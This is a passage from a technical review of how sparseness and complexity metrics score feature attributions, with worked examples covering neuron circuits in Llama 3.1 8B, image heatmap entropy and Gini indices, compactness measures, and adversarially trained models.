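| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

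For each template, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. The measure m was the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms. They set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and calculated

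faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that all the neurons are at their averages. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit to its averages and leaving everything else alone. They call the share of m that remains completeness, although it is unrelated to the property of Integrated Gradients with the same name. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The second score matters because a circuit could be enough for the task while the rest of the model could also do it unaided.

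The number of neurons needed depended heavily on whether the researchers counted the activations or the outputs of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer of the model has an MLP, which computes a large set of neuron activations and then combines them into a smaller output. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs.

The number needed also depended on the attribution method. With Integrated Gradients, it took somewhat more neurons than features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a few active features. RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear around the current input, closed this gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons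 per token, and the same neuron at two tokens counts as two.

Both methods explained the same model, and Arora and colleagues ran the final tests on the original network, not on RelP's linear approximation. The smaller circuits therefore came from a better ranking of neurons, not from a simpler model. A still better ranking might find a smaller set, so 200 is an upper limit on how many neurons this task needs.

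The explanation is much less sparse when measured in connections rather than neurons. The researchers ranked the connections between the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 of them to pass 80% faithfulness. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, but they also put the maximum at about 500,000 per example, which would make it 20%.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used a threshold count, keeping neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's top five next words. This left 257 neurons. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

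Arora and colleagues tested the groups by strengthening, weakening or reversing the neurons' activations. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except the "state" group. Adjusting one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. These tests show that the 23 chosen neurons influence the answer, but not how much of the model's behaviour those neurons could reproduce on their own. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

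## Image attributions and the position of pixels

Shuffling the pixels of a heatmap does not change its entropy, Gini index or threshold counts, because these metrics depend only on the pixels' values. Position still matters to people, who find a solid patch easier to read than the same pixels scattered across the image. Researchers have responded by measuring compactness, or how closely the important pixels lie together, and by building or scoring explanations from whole regions instead of single pixels.

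### Shuffling the pixels

Suppose an attribution for an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives equal weight to every pixel in a 32 × 80 rectangle and none to the rest. Its entropy is ln 2,560, or 7.85. Its Gini index is 1 − 2,560/50,176, or 0.95, and a threshold count gives 2,560. Scattering the 2,560 values at random over the image leaves all three scores the same, although a viewer would see specks instead of a rectangle.

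The Gini index discards pixel positions because its calculation sorts the attributions by value. *H-Sets* (2026) applies this sorting step to heatmaps from image classifiers. Entropy also discards the positions, because it is a sum over all the pixels.

The original effective complexity is an exception because it runs the model and would usually need more pixels after a shuffle. But it still doesn't measure layout, so a scattered explanation could score as well as a compact one if the model relied on scattered pixels.

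Results from Myana and colleagues show how much position can matter on real networks. One of the six methods they tested, Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), weights each feature by its squared gradient, which concentrates the attribution in a few very bright pixels. IDGI had the highest Gini index on five of six classifiers and the second-lowest entropy of fractional contributions on all six. It was also the worst method on every classifier at placing its attribution on the labelled object. A model can rely on the background, so this does not prove that IDGI was unfaithful, but the concentration scores did not reflect the poor placement.

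Compressed file size depends on where the pixels are, but here it was little better than measures that ignore position at identifying the method that located objects best. On the classifier ResNet101, JPEG compression reduced the maps from that method, the researchers' own, to 27% of their raw size and IDGI's maps to 28%.

### Why enlarged heatmaps have high entropy

Grad-CAM has the opposite problem, because its maps look simple but have high entropy. According to *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026), the maps start as a coarse grid, typically 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 for a 224 × 224 pixel image, which software then enlarges to full size.

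With a 7 × 7 grid, copying each cell 1,024 times adds 6.93 to the entropy, while the maximum for the whole image is only 10.82:

| Equally weighted cells | Entropy of the grid | Entropy of the enlarged map | Share of the maximum | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.93 | 64% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 8.54 | 79% | 0.90 |
| 17 | 2.83 | 9.76 | 90% | 0.65 |
| 49 | 3.89 | 10.82 | 100% | 0 |

Even a map with a single bright square scores 64% of the maximum. An attribution concentrated on 100 isolated pixels would have an entropy of 4.61, lower than that of any map enlarged in this way. Real software usually blends neighbouring cells, so actual scores differ somewhat from those in the table.

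Enlarging a heatmap does not change its Gini index, so if Grad-CAM also scores poorly on that metric, the reason must be that its bright cells cover much of the image.

### The warning from LATEC

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) noticed the conflict between complexity scores and the appearance of maps in LATEC, their benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics. They measured complexity by entropy, the Gini index and a threshold count they call effective complexity. The three metrics almost always agreed. Grad-CAM and similar methods scored as fairly complex, but their maps looked more localized and less noisy to the researchers than those of many methods with better scores.

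Klein and colleagues' explanation is that all three metrics treat each pixel independently and favour whichever method selects "the smallest set of single pixels". They suspect that this is less of a problem for small images such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. For larger inputs, they recommend developing new metrics or returning to user studies. Because all three metrics ignore the position of pixels, their close agreement offers little reassurance.

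Part of the conflict may come from how LATEC prepared the attributions. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, was simpler than Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 classifier. Its entropy was 9.74 against 10.16, and its Gini index was 0.66 against 0.59. LATEC ranked the two methods the other way round, but it kept only positive attributions. Grad-CAM++ has no negative values, while Integrated Gradients may have them at about half of all pixels. If its positive and negative values are similar in size, setting that half to zero would lower the entropy of Integrated Gradients to about 9.47 and raise its Gini index to about 0.79, which would be enough to reverse both comparisons.

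Some explanations should also cover a large area. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of a satellite image labelled "forest" that is almost entirely trees. One attribution method, which hid parts of the image in turn, produced an easily readable map that highlighted the forest evenly, but its Gini index was only 0.08. An LRP map that highlighted one small area scored 0.47, and the paper calls it misleading. A classifier could in principle recognise a forest from one corner, so the label alone does not show which map is more faithful. But the example shows that complexity metrics rest on the assumption that relevant pixels are concentrated in a small area, which suits photographs of single objects.

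### Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness

Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, propose a metric based on where the important pixels lie. Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness (MST-C) is higher when those pixels are close together and occupy a small part of the image. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take absolute values and keep the top 20% of pixels. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, this leaves about 10,035.
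2. Link each of these pixels to its 500 nearest neighbours among them. The length of a link is the distance between the two pixels.
3. Find the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all n pixels with the smallest total length L. The cohesion score is n/L.
4. Draw the convex hull, which is the outline that a rubber band would form around all the pixels. If its area is A, the spread score is 1/√A.
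5. Multiply the two scores together, then multiply the result by the length of the image's diagonal, D, which is about 317 pixels.

The formula is therefore

MST-C = D × (n / L) × (1 / √A)

The four features of the worked example can serve as pixels if the threshold keeps all of them. In a 2 × 2 block, the tree has a length of 3 and the hull has an area of 1, so the product before multiplying by D is 4/3, or 1.33. If the pixels move to the corners of a square with sides of 10, the tree length becomes 30, the area becomes 100, and the product falls to 0.013. The entropy is 1.28 in both cases.

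Mesgari and colleagues tested the metric on 250 images from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. For the ResNet34 classifier, five of their six attribution methods scored as follows:

| Method | MST-C | Tree length L | Hull size √A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 265 ± 48 | 10,052 | 124 |
| LRP, flat rule | 145 ± 12 | 10,873 | 203 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 131 ± 11 | 11,561 | 210 |
| SHAP | 116 ± 6 | 12,470 | 220 |
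| Integrated Gradients | 116 ± 4 | 12,463 | 220 |

(The paper labels the last column as the area itself, but an area of 220 could not hold 10,000 pixels. The published scores are also about 100 times what the formula gives.)

This ranking matches the appearance of the maps better than the entropy ranking does. Grad-CAM scores highest, and the two methods with the most scattered pixels score lowest. But the score for LRP with the epsilon rule is inflated, which Mesgari and colleagues trace to shortcut connections in the ResNet. These connections break the attribution into small isolated clusters. On the other two networks they tested, the same rule scored about 120, close to Integrated Gradients.

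Most of Grad-CAM's lead comes from its hull size, which is 44% smaller than that of Integrated Gradients, while its tree is only 19% shorter. Hulls are sensitive to stray pixels. On the published scale, a solid square of 100 × 100 pixels would score about 320. Adding one pixel in each corner of the image would cut the score to about 137, although a viewer would hardly notice the difference.

Keeping exactly 20% of the pixels is also a problem when the object is small. If an object covers 5% of the image and the attribution highlights it perfectly, three quarters of the kept pixels still have to come from the background. If the method gives small non-zero values everywhere, the score would then depend mostly on where these unimportant background pixels are.

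### How compactness relates to the other metrics

Mesgari and colleagues also compared MST-C with the three complexity metrics from Quantus, separately for each attribution method and network. More compact maps tended to have a higher Gini index, a lower entropy and a lower threshold count. The correlation with the Gini index reached 0.85 for LRP with the flat rule on SimCLR, a network trained without labels. Faint background noise probably explains much of these correlations, since it makes a map less concentrated and scatters pixels across the image.

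Even with a correlation of 0.85, the Gini index accounts for only about 72% of the variation in compactness. Mesgari and colleagues give an example of two maps with nearly the same effective complexity, 50,172 and 50,176, but compactness scores of 161 and 125. The example is weak because the threshold count included almost every pixel in both maps.

The metric also favours large blobs. Mesgari and colleagues showed this with a version of LRP that spreads relevance evenly over each neuron's receptive field in a chosen number of the lowest layers. Compactness peaked at 308 with ten such layers, while the maps looked best with about one. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that coarse maps can be a problem in practice, since a dermatologist may need to see whether a mole's border is irregular, and a blob over the whole mole doesn't show that. Their method, RefineCAM, sharpens coarse maps by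 multiplying them with finer ones from earlier layers.

Scores also depend on the threshold. As Mesgari and colleagues reduced the share of pixels kept from 90% to 10%, the scores of SHAP and Integrated Gradients fell, while Grad-CAM's rose quickly. The ranking of methods changed little. The number of neighbours in the second step matters much less, and scores were stable from about five upwards.

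Mesgari and colleagues say that MST-C quantifies which heatmaps people find legible, but they ran no user study. Their evidence comes from comparisons with other metrics and from how example maps look. The ratings collected by Bhusal and colleagues suggest that layout matters to people, since smoothing made heatmaps much more popular while barely changing their Gini index. Nobody has shown that MST-C predicts such preferences, and its designers do not present it as a measure of faithfulness.

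### Explanations restricted to smooth regions

Another approach is to make the explanation compact from the start. Karimzadeh and colleagues explain a prediction by drawing a single smooth outline on the image. The outline has a centre and a radius that varies with direction as a sum of five waves. This takes only 13 numbers, while an ordinary heatmap takes one per pixel.

To find the outline, the method makes two copies of the image, one blurred outside the outline and the other blurred inside it. An optimizer then adjusts the outline's 13 numbers to keep the network's internal representation of the first copy close to that of the original image and to move the second copy's representation away from it. Penalties discourage large areas and wavy edges. The search takes about nine seconds per image, while Integrated Gradients takes a tenth of a second.

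Karimzadeh and colleagues compared their outlines with four other methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. One of these, Smooth Mask, optimizes a similar objective but can choose a region of any shape. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Method | Entropy | Gini index | Faithfulness correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 10.16 | 0.589 | 0.070 (0.004 to 0.137) |
| Gradient SHAP | 10.12 | 0.604 | 0.036 (−0.027 to 0.099) |
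| Grad-CAM++ | 9.74 | 0.658 | 0.090 (0.018 to 0.161) |
| Extremal Contour | 8.88 | 0.855 | 0.050 (−0.022 to 0.122) |
| Smooth Mask | 8.69 | 0.907 | 0.091 (0.029 to 0.153) |

The outlines are much simpler than the gradient-based maps, but there is no sign that they are more faithful. All five correlations are close to zero and their intervals overlap.

In the main results, the outlines do better on DINO, another network trained without labels, where their faithfulness of 0.045 is the highest of the five methods. But the appendix gives −0.033 for the same test, with an interval from −0.118 to 0.051, so the claim that the outlines keep a positive correlation on DINO is doubtful.

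For an outline, entropy and the Gini index both measure only the enclosed area. The explanation is close to a mask of ones and zeros, and a mask that selects k pixels has an entropy of ln k. An entropy of 8.88 therefore corresponds to about 7,200 pixels, or 14% of the image, which implies a Gini index of about 0.86, almost exactly the reported value. Neither score reflects the smoothness of the shape, which is the method's main advantage. Smooth Mask scores slightly better, although its regions may be fragmented.

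Smoothness also has drawbacks. A straight line from the centre to any point inside the outline must stay inside it, so the region cannot have holes or deep hollows and fits long, thin objects poorly. The region may enclose pixels that the model does not use, and it gives all the enclosed pixels the same credit. Karimzadeh and colleagues extend the method to several outlines for images with more than one object, but in one case they show, four outlines failed to cover the objects.

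An optimizer that can set every pixel freely can find a pattern that changes the network's output without showing anything meaningful. Restricting it to 13 numbers gives it much less freedom to do this.

### Scoring by segment

Evaluators can also keep the usual heatmaps and metrics but treat each segment of the image as one feature. They add up the attributions in each segment and compute the score from the totals. Saifullah and colleagues do this for scanned documents, using entropy, the Gini index and effective complexity. For effective complexity, they alter whole groups of inputs in order of attribution.

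The rectangle of 32 × 80 pixels shows the benefit. With the image divided into 196 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, the rectangle can fill exactly ten:

| Layout of the 2,560 pixels | Entropy by pixel | Gini index by pixel | Entropy by block | Gini index by block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 7.85 | 0.95 | 2.30 | 0.95 |
| Scattered at random | 7.85 | 0.95 | about 5.24 | about 0.15 |

Scoring by block also removes most of the penalty for enlarging a map. Each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers four blocks instead of 1,024 pixels, so enlargement adds 1.39 to the entropy instead of 6.93.

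Square blocks can cut across objects, so many researchers instead use superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes a common algorithm, SLIC, which clusters pixels by three colour values and two coordinates. SLIC reduces thousands of pixels to a few hundred segments that tend to follow the edges of objects.

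The score then depends on the segmentation. Klein and colleagues found that on one set of medical scans, the segmentation algorithm sometimes produced only two segments, the object and the background. With two segments, the Gini index cannot exceed 0.5, however concentrated the attribution is.

Segments of unequal size also distort the score when attributions are summed within each segment. If one segment covers 90% of the image and another covers 10%, an attribution spread evenly over the pixels gives totals in the ratio 9 to 1 and a Gini index of 0.4. Averaging within each segment instead gives the correct score of 0. IROF, a faithfulness test that removes whole segments, ranks them by their average attribution.

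Evaluators must also decide whether to take absolute values before or after summing the pixel attributions in each segment. If they sum first, positive and negative noise largely cancels, but so do real effects with opposite signs. If they take absolute values first, the noise accumulates, and a large segment of irrelevant background can get a high total.

Segment scores still do not depend on where the segments are in the image. Ten neighbouring blocks score the same as ten blocks spread across it.

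Segments can also be used to build an explanation that is tested on the model. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) looks for a set of pixels that is enough on its own to preserve the prediction. Because choosing single pixels can produce highly fragmented regions, the paper also offers a version that selects whole superpixels. This version includes a superpixel when enough of its pixels have high attributions, and sets the cut-off as high as possible without changing the prediction. Counting the selected superpixels would give a version of effective complexity in units that a person can see.

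## Training models whose attributions are sparser

Researchers can train a model to depend on fewer features instead of simplifying its explanations. The same attribution method then produces sparser results. The usual way to do this is adversarial training, which engineers developed to protect models from tampered inputs.

### Why weak features lose their weight

Chalasani and colleagues consider an attacker who can change every feature of an input by up to ε. In a one-layer model, the output depends on a weighted sum of the features. The most damaging attack moves every feature by the full ε in the harmful direction, which shifts the sum by ε × Σ|wᵢ|. With the worked example's weights and ε = 0.1, the shift is 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.

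Every weight adds to this damage in proportion to its size, regardless of how much its feature helps with prediction, so only strongly predictive features are worth the extra risk.

The theorem makes this precise for a model that separates two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. After shifting each feature so that its two class averages are equally far from zero, Chalasani and colleagues define its strength aᵢ as the average of y × xᵢ. Suppose a feature has a non-zero weight with the correct sign. In one training step with a learning rate of 1, the expected change in the size of that weight satisfies

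expected change in |wᵢ| ≤ s × (|aᵢ| − ε)

where s is the average slope of the loss, which is never negative and is the same for all features. With ε = 0.1, a feature of strength 0.05 loses at least 0.05s from its weight on average, while the weight of a feature of strength 0.5 can grow by up to 0.4s. Ordinary training corresponds to ε = 0, so nothing in the bound forces the weak feature's weight to shrink.

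The proof assumes a convex loss that never falls as the prediction gets worse, such as the standard logistic and hinge losses. It also assumes that the feature is independent of the others given the label. A more general version applies to groups of features that are independent of the rest, but this is still a strong assumption for images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

The theorem also describes only one average training step. Chalasani and colleagues considered the finished model too difficult to analyse. A weight that reaches exactly zero starts to grow again if its feature has any association with the label, so weak features should end up with weights near zero rather than exactly zero.

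A second result connects the weights to the attribution. For a one-layer model, Integrated Gradients has an exact formula:

IGᵢ = (f(x) − f(x′)) × wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

Each feature gets its share of the change in the weighted sum, so a weight near zero gives an attribution near zero.

Suppose training removed the two smaller weights in the worked example, leaving f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂. The attribution would change from (4, 3, 2, 1) to (4, 3, 0, 0), and its Gini index would rise from 0.25 to 0.54. The new attribution is exact for the new model, whereas setting the two smallest values in the original model's attribution to zero would give the same four numbers but would not be exact for the original model.

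Chalasani and colleagues also prove that adversarial training of a one-layer model is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on unstable explanations. The penalty is the largest total attribution, computed on the loss, between an input and any other input within ε of it. For these models, adversarial training should therefore make attributions sparser and more stable.

### Sparseness gains on five datasets

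Chalasani and colleagues compared adversarial training with L1 regularization, which adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. They trained convolutional networks on three image datasets and logistic regression, a one-layer model, on two tables. The gains in the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients, compared with ordinary training, were:

| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, L1 | Accuracy lost |
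|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (table) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (table) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

The effect appears with DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, as well as with Integrated Gradients. Adversarial training raised the Gini index of DeepSHAP attributions by 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST, while L1 regularization raised it by less than 0.01 on both.

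On the tabular datasets, L1 regularization made attributions almost as sparse as adversarial training did. This is expected in theory, because the damage an attacker does to a one-layer model is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which L1 regularization penalizes. L1 regularization is arguably better on Spambase, where it achieved most of the gain in sparsity with a ninth of the accuracy loss.

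L1 regularization did little to make attributions sparser on the images. Most weights in a deep network are not tied to a single pixel, so shrinking them need not reduce the number of pixels that matter. Chalasani and colleagues conclude that the sparse attributions of deep networks do not necessarily come from sparse weights, so their theorem does not explain their image results.

They measured sparseness and accuracy, but not faithfulness. This omission matters less for the tabular data, because the formula for Integrated Gradients gives each feature's exact share of the weighted sum. For the convolutional networks, a higher Gini index could mean that the network used fewer pixels or that the attribution missed more of the pixels the network used.

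### Extending the theory to deeper networks

*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) gives an approximate argument, for networks with any number of layers, that adversarial training is roughly ordinary training with a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients. A small change to the input alters the loss by about the sum of each feature's change times its gradient. If every feature can change by up to ε, the worst-case increase in the loss is about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, and this increase acts as the penalty.

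The penalty favours concentrated gradients because it increases with the sum of their absolute values. For example, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have about the same Euclidean length, but their absolute values add up to 1 and about 1.41, respectively. The approximation holds only for small attacks, since its error grows with the square of the attack size ε.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. As the amount of data and the number of neurons grow and ε shrinks towards zero, the networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. If several classifiers achieve that loss, training selects one with the smallest combination of average absolute gradients and network complexity.

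The proof covers a close variant of standard adversarial training and requires weight decay, a penalty on large weights, of comparable strength. Lunk and colleagues tested for the same pattern in deep networks, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered the sum of the absolute gradients and left more gradients below fixed thresholds.

Shrinking every gradient by the same factor would also produce both changes, without making the map more concentrated. The Hoyer measure is more informative because it ignores scale, and it also rose with stronger attacks. It did not rise with more weight decay, or with training against attacks limited by Euclidean length. The result for Euclidean attacks fits the theory, because a penalty on Euclidean length is about the same for (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). Lunk and colleagues did not test whether the sparser maps were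 faithful.

### Retraining compared with editing the map

Gong and colleagues present adversarial training as an alternative to sparsifying a saliency map after computing it. They illustrate the difference with one image:

| Saliency map | Gini index | Relative fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, ordinary network | 41.64% | 100% |
| The same map, sparsified afterwards | 71.53% | 17.16% |
| Plain gradient, network trained with an elastic-net penalty | 69.99% | 100% |

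An elastic-net penalty combines the sum of the absolute gradients with the sum of their squares. Gong and colleagues impose this penalty indirectly, through their choice of attacks during training. When they added gradient penalties directly to the loss, the maps did not become well structured.

The fidelity score comes from a deletion test, and higher is better. "Relative" means that the researchers divide each map's score by the score of the plain gradient map for the same network. The map in the last row is the plain gradient map, so its score is divided by itself. Its relative score would be 100% even if the network were badly trained, whereas the sparsified map's could be lower.

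The supplement to *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* explains this choice by saying that absolute scores depend on how confident a network is, so comparing them between networks could be unfair. This is a real problem, but dividing by each network's own score removes the comparison, so the 100% does not show that the new map describes its network as well as the old map described the old one.

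The example image also makes sparsification look unusually harmful. Sparsifying the plain gradient reduced fidelity by 83% for that image, but in the supplement's results for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it reduced fidelity by 2.75% after 20 deletion steps, 19% after 50 and 36% after 100.

Gong and colleagues also report a score that can be compared between networks. DiffROAR removes either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels from the whole dataset, trains a new network on each version and takes the difference in accuracy. A higher score means that the top pixels carried more information about the label. Some of the results on ImageNette were:

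| Training | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.53% | 1.81% | 89.04% |
| L1 penalty on gradients, ε = 0.01 | 56.73% | 2.95% | 90.46% |
| L1 penalty on gradients, ε = 0.05 | 62.04% | 2.12% | 84.13% |
| L1 penalty on gradients, ε = 0.10 | 65.53% | 1.97% | 78.85% |
| Elastic net, best DiffROAR | 57.35% | 3.24% | 87.67% |
| Penalty on patches of pixels, strongest | 52.70% | 0.40% | 83.80% |

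Mild adversarial training improved both sparseness and DiffROAR. Stronger training made the maps even sparser, but DiffROAR fell almost to its original level and accuracy dropped by ten points. The differences in DiffROAR are small. The score also depends on whether the pixels are informative, not on whether the original network used them.

A test on artificial images has a similar limitation. Gong and colleagues knew which regions distinguished the classes, and elastic-net training raised the share of highlighted pixels in those regions from 16% to 31%. This suggests that the new network responded more to the intended features. But the old map may also have been accurate, because the old network may have relied on other parts of the image.

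### Faithfulness and stability after adversarial training

Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness for each network with ROAD, a removal test that fills in deleted pixels from their neighbours. A higher score means accuracy falls faster when the top-ranked pixels are removed. From each dataset, they used 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly, so every network started from the same accuracy.

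They also measured output stability, which compares how much an attribution changes with how much the network's outputs change. Lower is better. The table gives each score for ordinary training, then for adversarial training:

| Dataset and method | Gini index | ROAD | Output stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient saliency | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.22 → 0.21 | 11.03 → 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.32 → 0.31 | 7.26 → 9.19 |
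| CIFAR-10, gradient saliency | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 2.33 → 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.42 → 0.49 | 4.25 → 4.48 |
| ImageNette, gradient saliency | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 2.74 → 2.88 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.33 → 0.40 | 5.56 → 5.60 |

Sparseness, measured by the Gini index, rose in all six cases, but faithfulness, measured by ROAD, rose in only three. ROAD fell slightly in the case with the largest Gini gain, 0.20, while a case with a Gini gain of only 0.03 had one of the two largest ROAD increases.

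Even the increases are hard to interpret, because the networks may react differently to altered images. A network that loses accuracy quickly no matter which pixels are removed would score well on ROAD even if its attribution map were no better.

After adversarial training, the attribution maps changed less when the researchers added random noise to the images, but output stability worsened in all six cases. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps partly restored output stability, but it remained worse than with ordinary training.

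Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, much larger drops than Chalasani and colleagues reported.

Adversarial training does not always make attributions sparser. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on American and German traffic signs. With the same type of network for both, adversarial training lowered the Gini index by 0.03 to 0.05 on the American signs and raised it by only 0.01 to 0.03 on the German ones. Suwal and colleagues suggest the images' low resolution is responsible, but the images in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are also small.

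They also tried pruning, which removes a network's less important weights. Pruning after training changed the Gini index by at most 0.01. But on the American signs, removing the pixels ranked highest by gradient saliency lowered accuracy faster in these pruned networks than in the ordinary or adversarially trained ones. By this test, explanations became more faithful without becoming sparser, although pruned networks may simply be easier to disrupt.

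### Malware detectors that need evenly spread attributions

Security researchers sometimes want attributions spread over many features. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), Melis, Scalas and colleagues studied detectors based on Drebin, which describes an app by more than a million yes-or-no features, including the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. An attacker can safely add an unused permission, but changing too many features could break the malware. If a detector relies heavily on a few features, a few additions may be enough to fool it.

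One defence, Sec-SVM, is a linear malware classifier that caps the size of each weight, which forces it to spread its reliance over more features. An attacker had to add more than 20 features on average to fool it, but it detected slightly less malware under normal conditions.

Melis and colleagues measured how evenly each attribution was spread, using two scores that reverse familiar sparseness metrics. The first is 1 minus the Gini index divided by its maximum, which gives 0.67 for the worked example. The second is the average absolute attribution divided by the largest, which equals 1 minus the mass-around-zero score and gives 0.625 for the same example. Higher scores are better for the defender.

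Samples with more even attributions were generally harder to disguise. For gradient times input, the correlation between the first score and robustness ranged from 0.47 to 0.80 across five classifiers on one dataset. It was weaker for the four linear classifiers on a newer dataset, ranging from 0.18 to 0.61. Plain gradients were not useful for predicting robustness, because a linear model has the same gradient for every app, and for the one nonlinear classifier the correlation was 0.04 on the first dataset and −0.78 on the second.

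These findings do not contradict the theory of adversarial training, because the attackers have different powers. Consider three linear models whose weights add up to 10, and the most an attacker can change their output:

| Weights | Every feature changes by 0.1 | One feature changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 10 |
| (4, 3, 2, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 1 | 2.5 |

Robustness can favour either sparse or even attributions, depending on the attack. If an attacker can alter every pixel slightly, the damage depends on the total weight, so dropping weak features makes the model safer. Spreading the weight more evenly helps when an attacker can alter a few features completely, because such an attack targets the largest weights. Both sparse and even attributions can be faithful to the models they describe.

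### A sparser explanation of a different model

Retraining can produce a sparser attribution without removing anything from the explanation, because the new model may depend on fewer features. But the new attribution does not explain the old model's decisions. If a bank has already turned down an applicant, it has to explain the model that made the decision. The bank could choose a model with sparser attributions before deployment, but it would have to accept any loss of accuracy.

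The two models may also give different decisions for the same person. In the worked example, removing the two smaller weights lowers the output from 10 to 7. With a cut-off of 8.5, the original model would approve the applicant and the simpler one would not.

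## How sparseness can rise without fidelity

Adversarial training makes attributions sparser by changing the model. Editing the attributions directly can improve the scores just as much without changing the model. The formulas for entropy and the Gini index use only the attribution values, so any edit that concentrates those values improves both scores, whether or not the edited attribution describes the model better.

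### Editing the worked example

The table shows four edits to the exact attribution of f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄. The last column gives the faithfulness correlation when features are removed one at a time.

| Edit | Attribution | Entropy | Gini index | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3, 2, 1) | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Reverse the order | (1, 2, 3, 4) | 1.28 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Keep only the largest value | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
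| Move that value to x₄ | (0, 0, 0, 4) | 0 | 0.75 | −0.77 |
| Square every value | (16, 9, 4, 1) | 1.08 | 0.42 | 0.98 |

The two single-feature attributions have the best possible complexity scores, although one credits the most important feature and the other the least important. The exact attribution and its reverse tie for the worst complexity scores in the table.

Squaring is the hardest of these edits to detect, because it leaves the deletion and insertion curves unchanged. Raising every value to the tenth power increases sparseness further, lowering the entropy to 0.22 and raising the Gini index to 0.72, but the deletion area stays at 0.375 and the correlation is still 0.80. Checking completeness doesn't reveal the squaring either, because the squares can be rescaled to (5.33, 3, 1.33, 0.33), which again sum to 10. Infidelity does reveal it, rising from 0 to 0.67 for the rescaled squares.

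A small increase in a feature's absolute attribution lowers the entropy, H, if the feature's share is above e^(−H). If the share is below that value, a small decrease lowers H. In the worked example, this threshold is 1/3.6, or about 0.28. A procedure that minimizes entropy would inflate the attributions of x₁ and x₂ and shrink those of x₃ and x₄, even though all four are already correct.

### When the model uses every feature equally

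Suppose the model is f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, with the same input of ones and baseline of zeros. The exact attribution, (1, 1, 1, 1), has an entropy of 1.39 and a Gini index of 0, the worst possible scores on both metrics. The attribution (4, 0, 0, 0) has the best possible scores and still adds up to the model's output, but its infidelity is 3, compared with 0 for the exact attribution.

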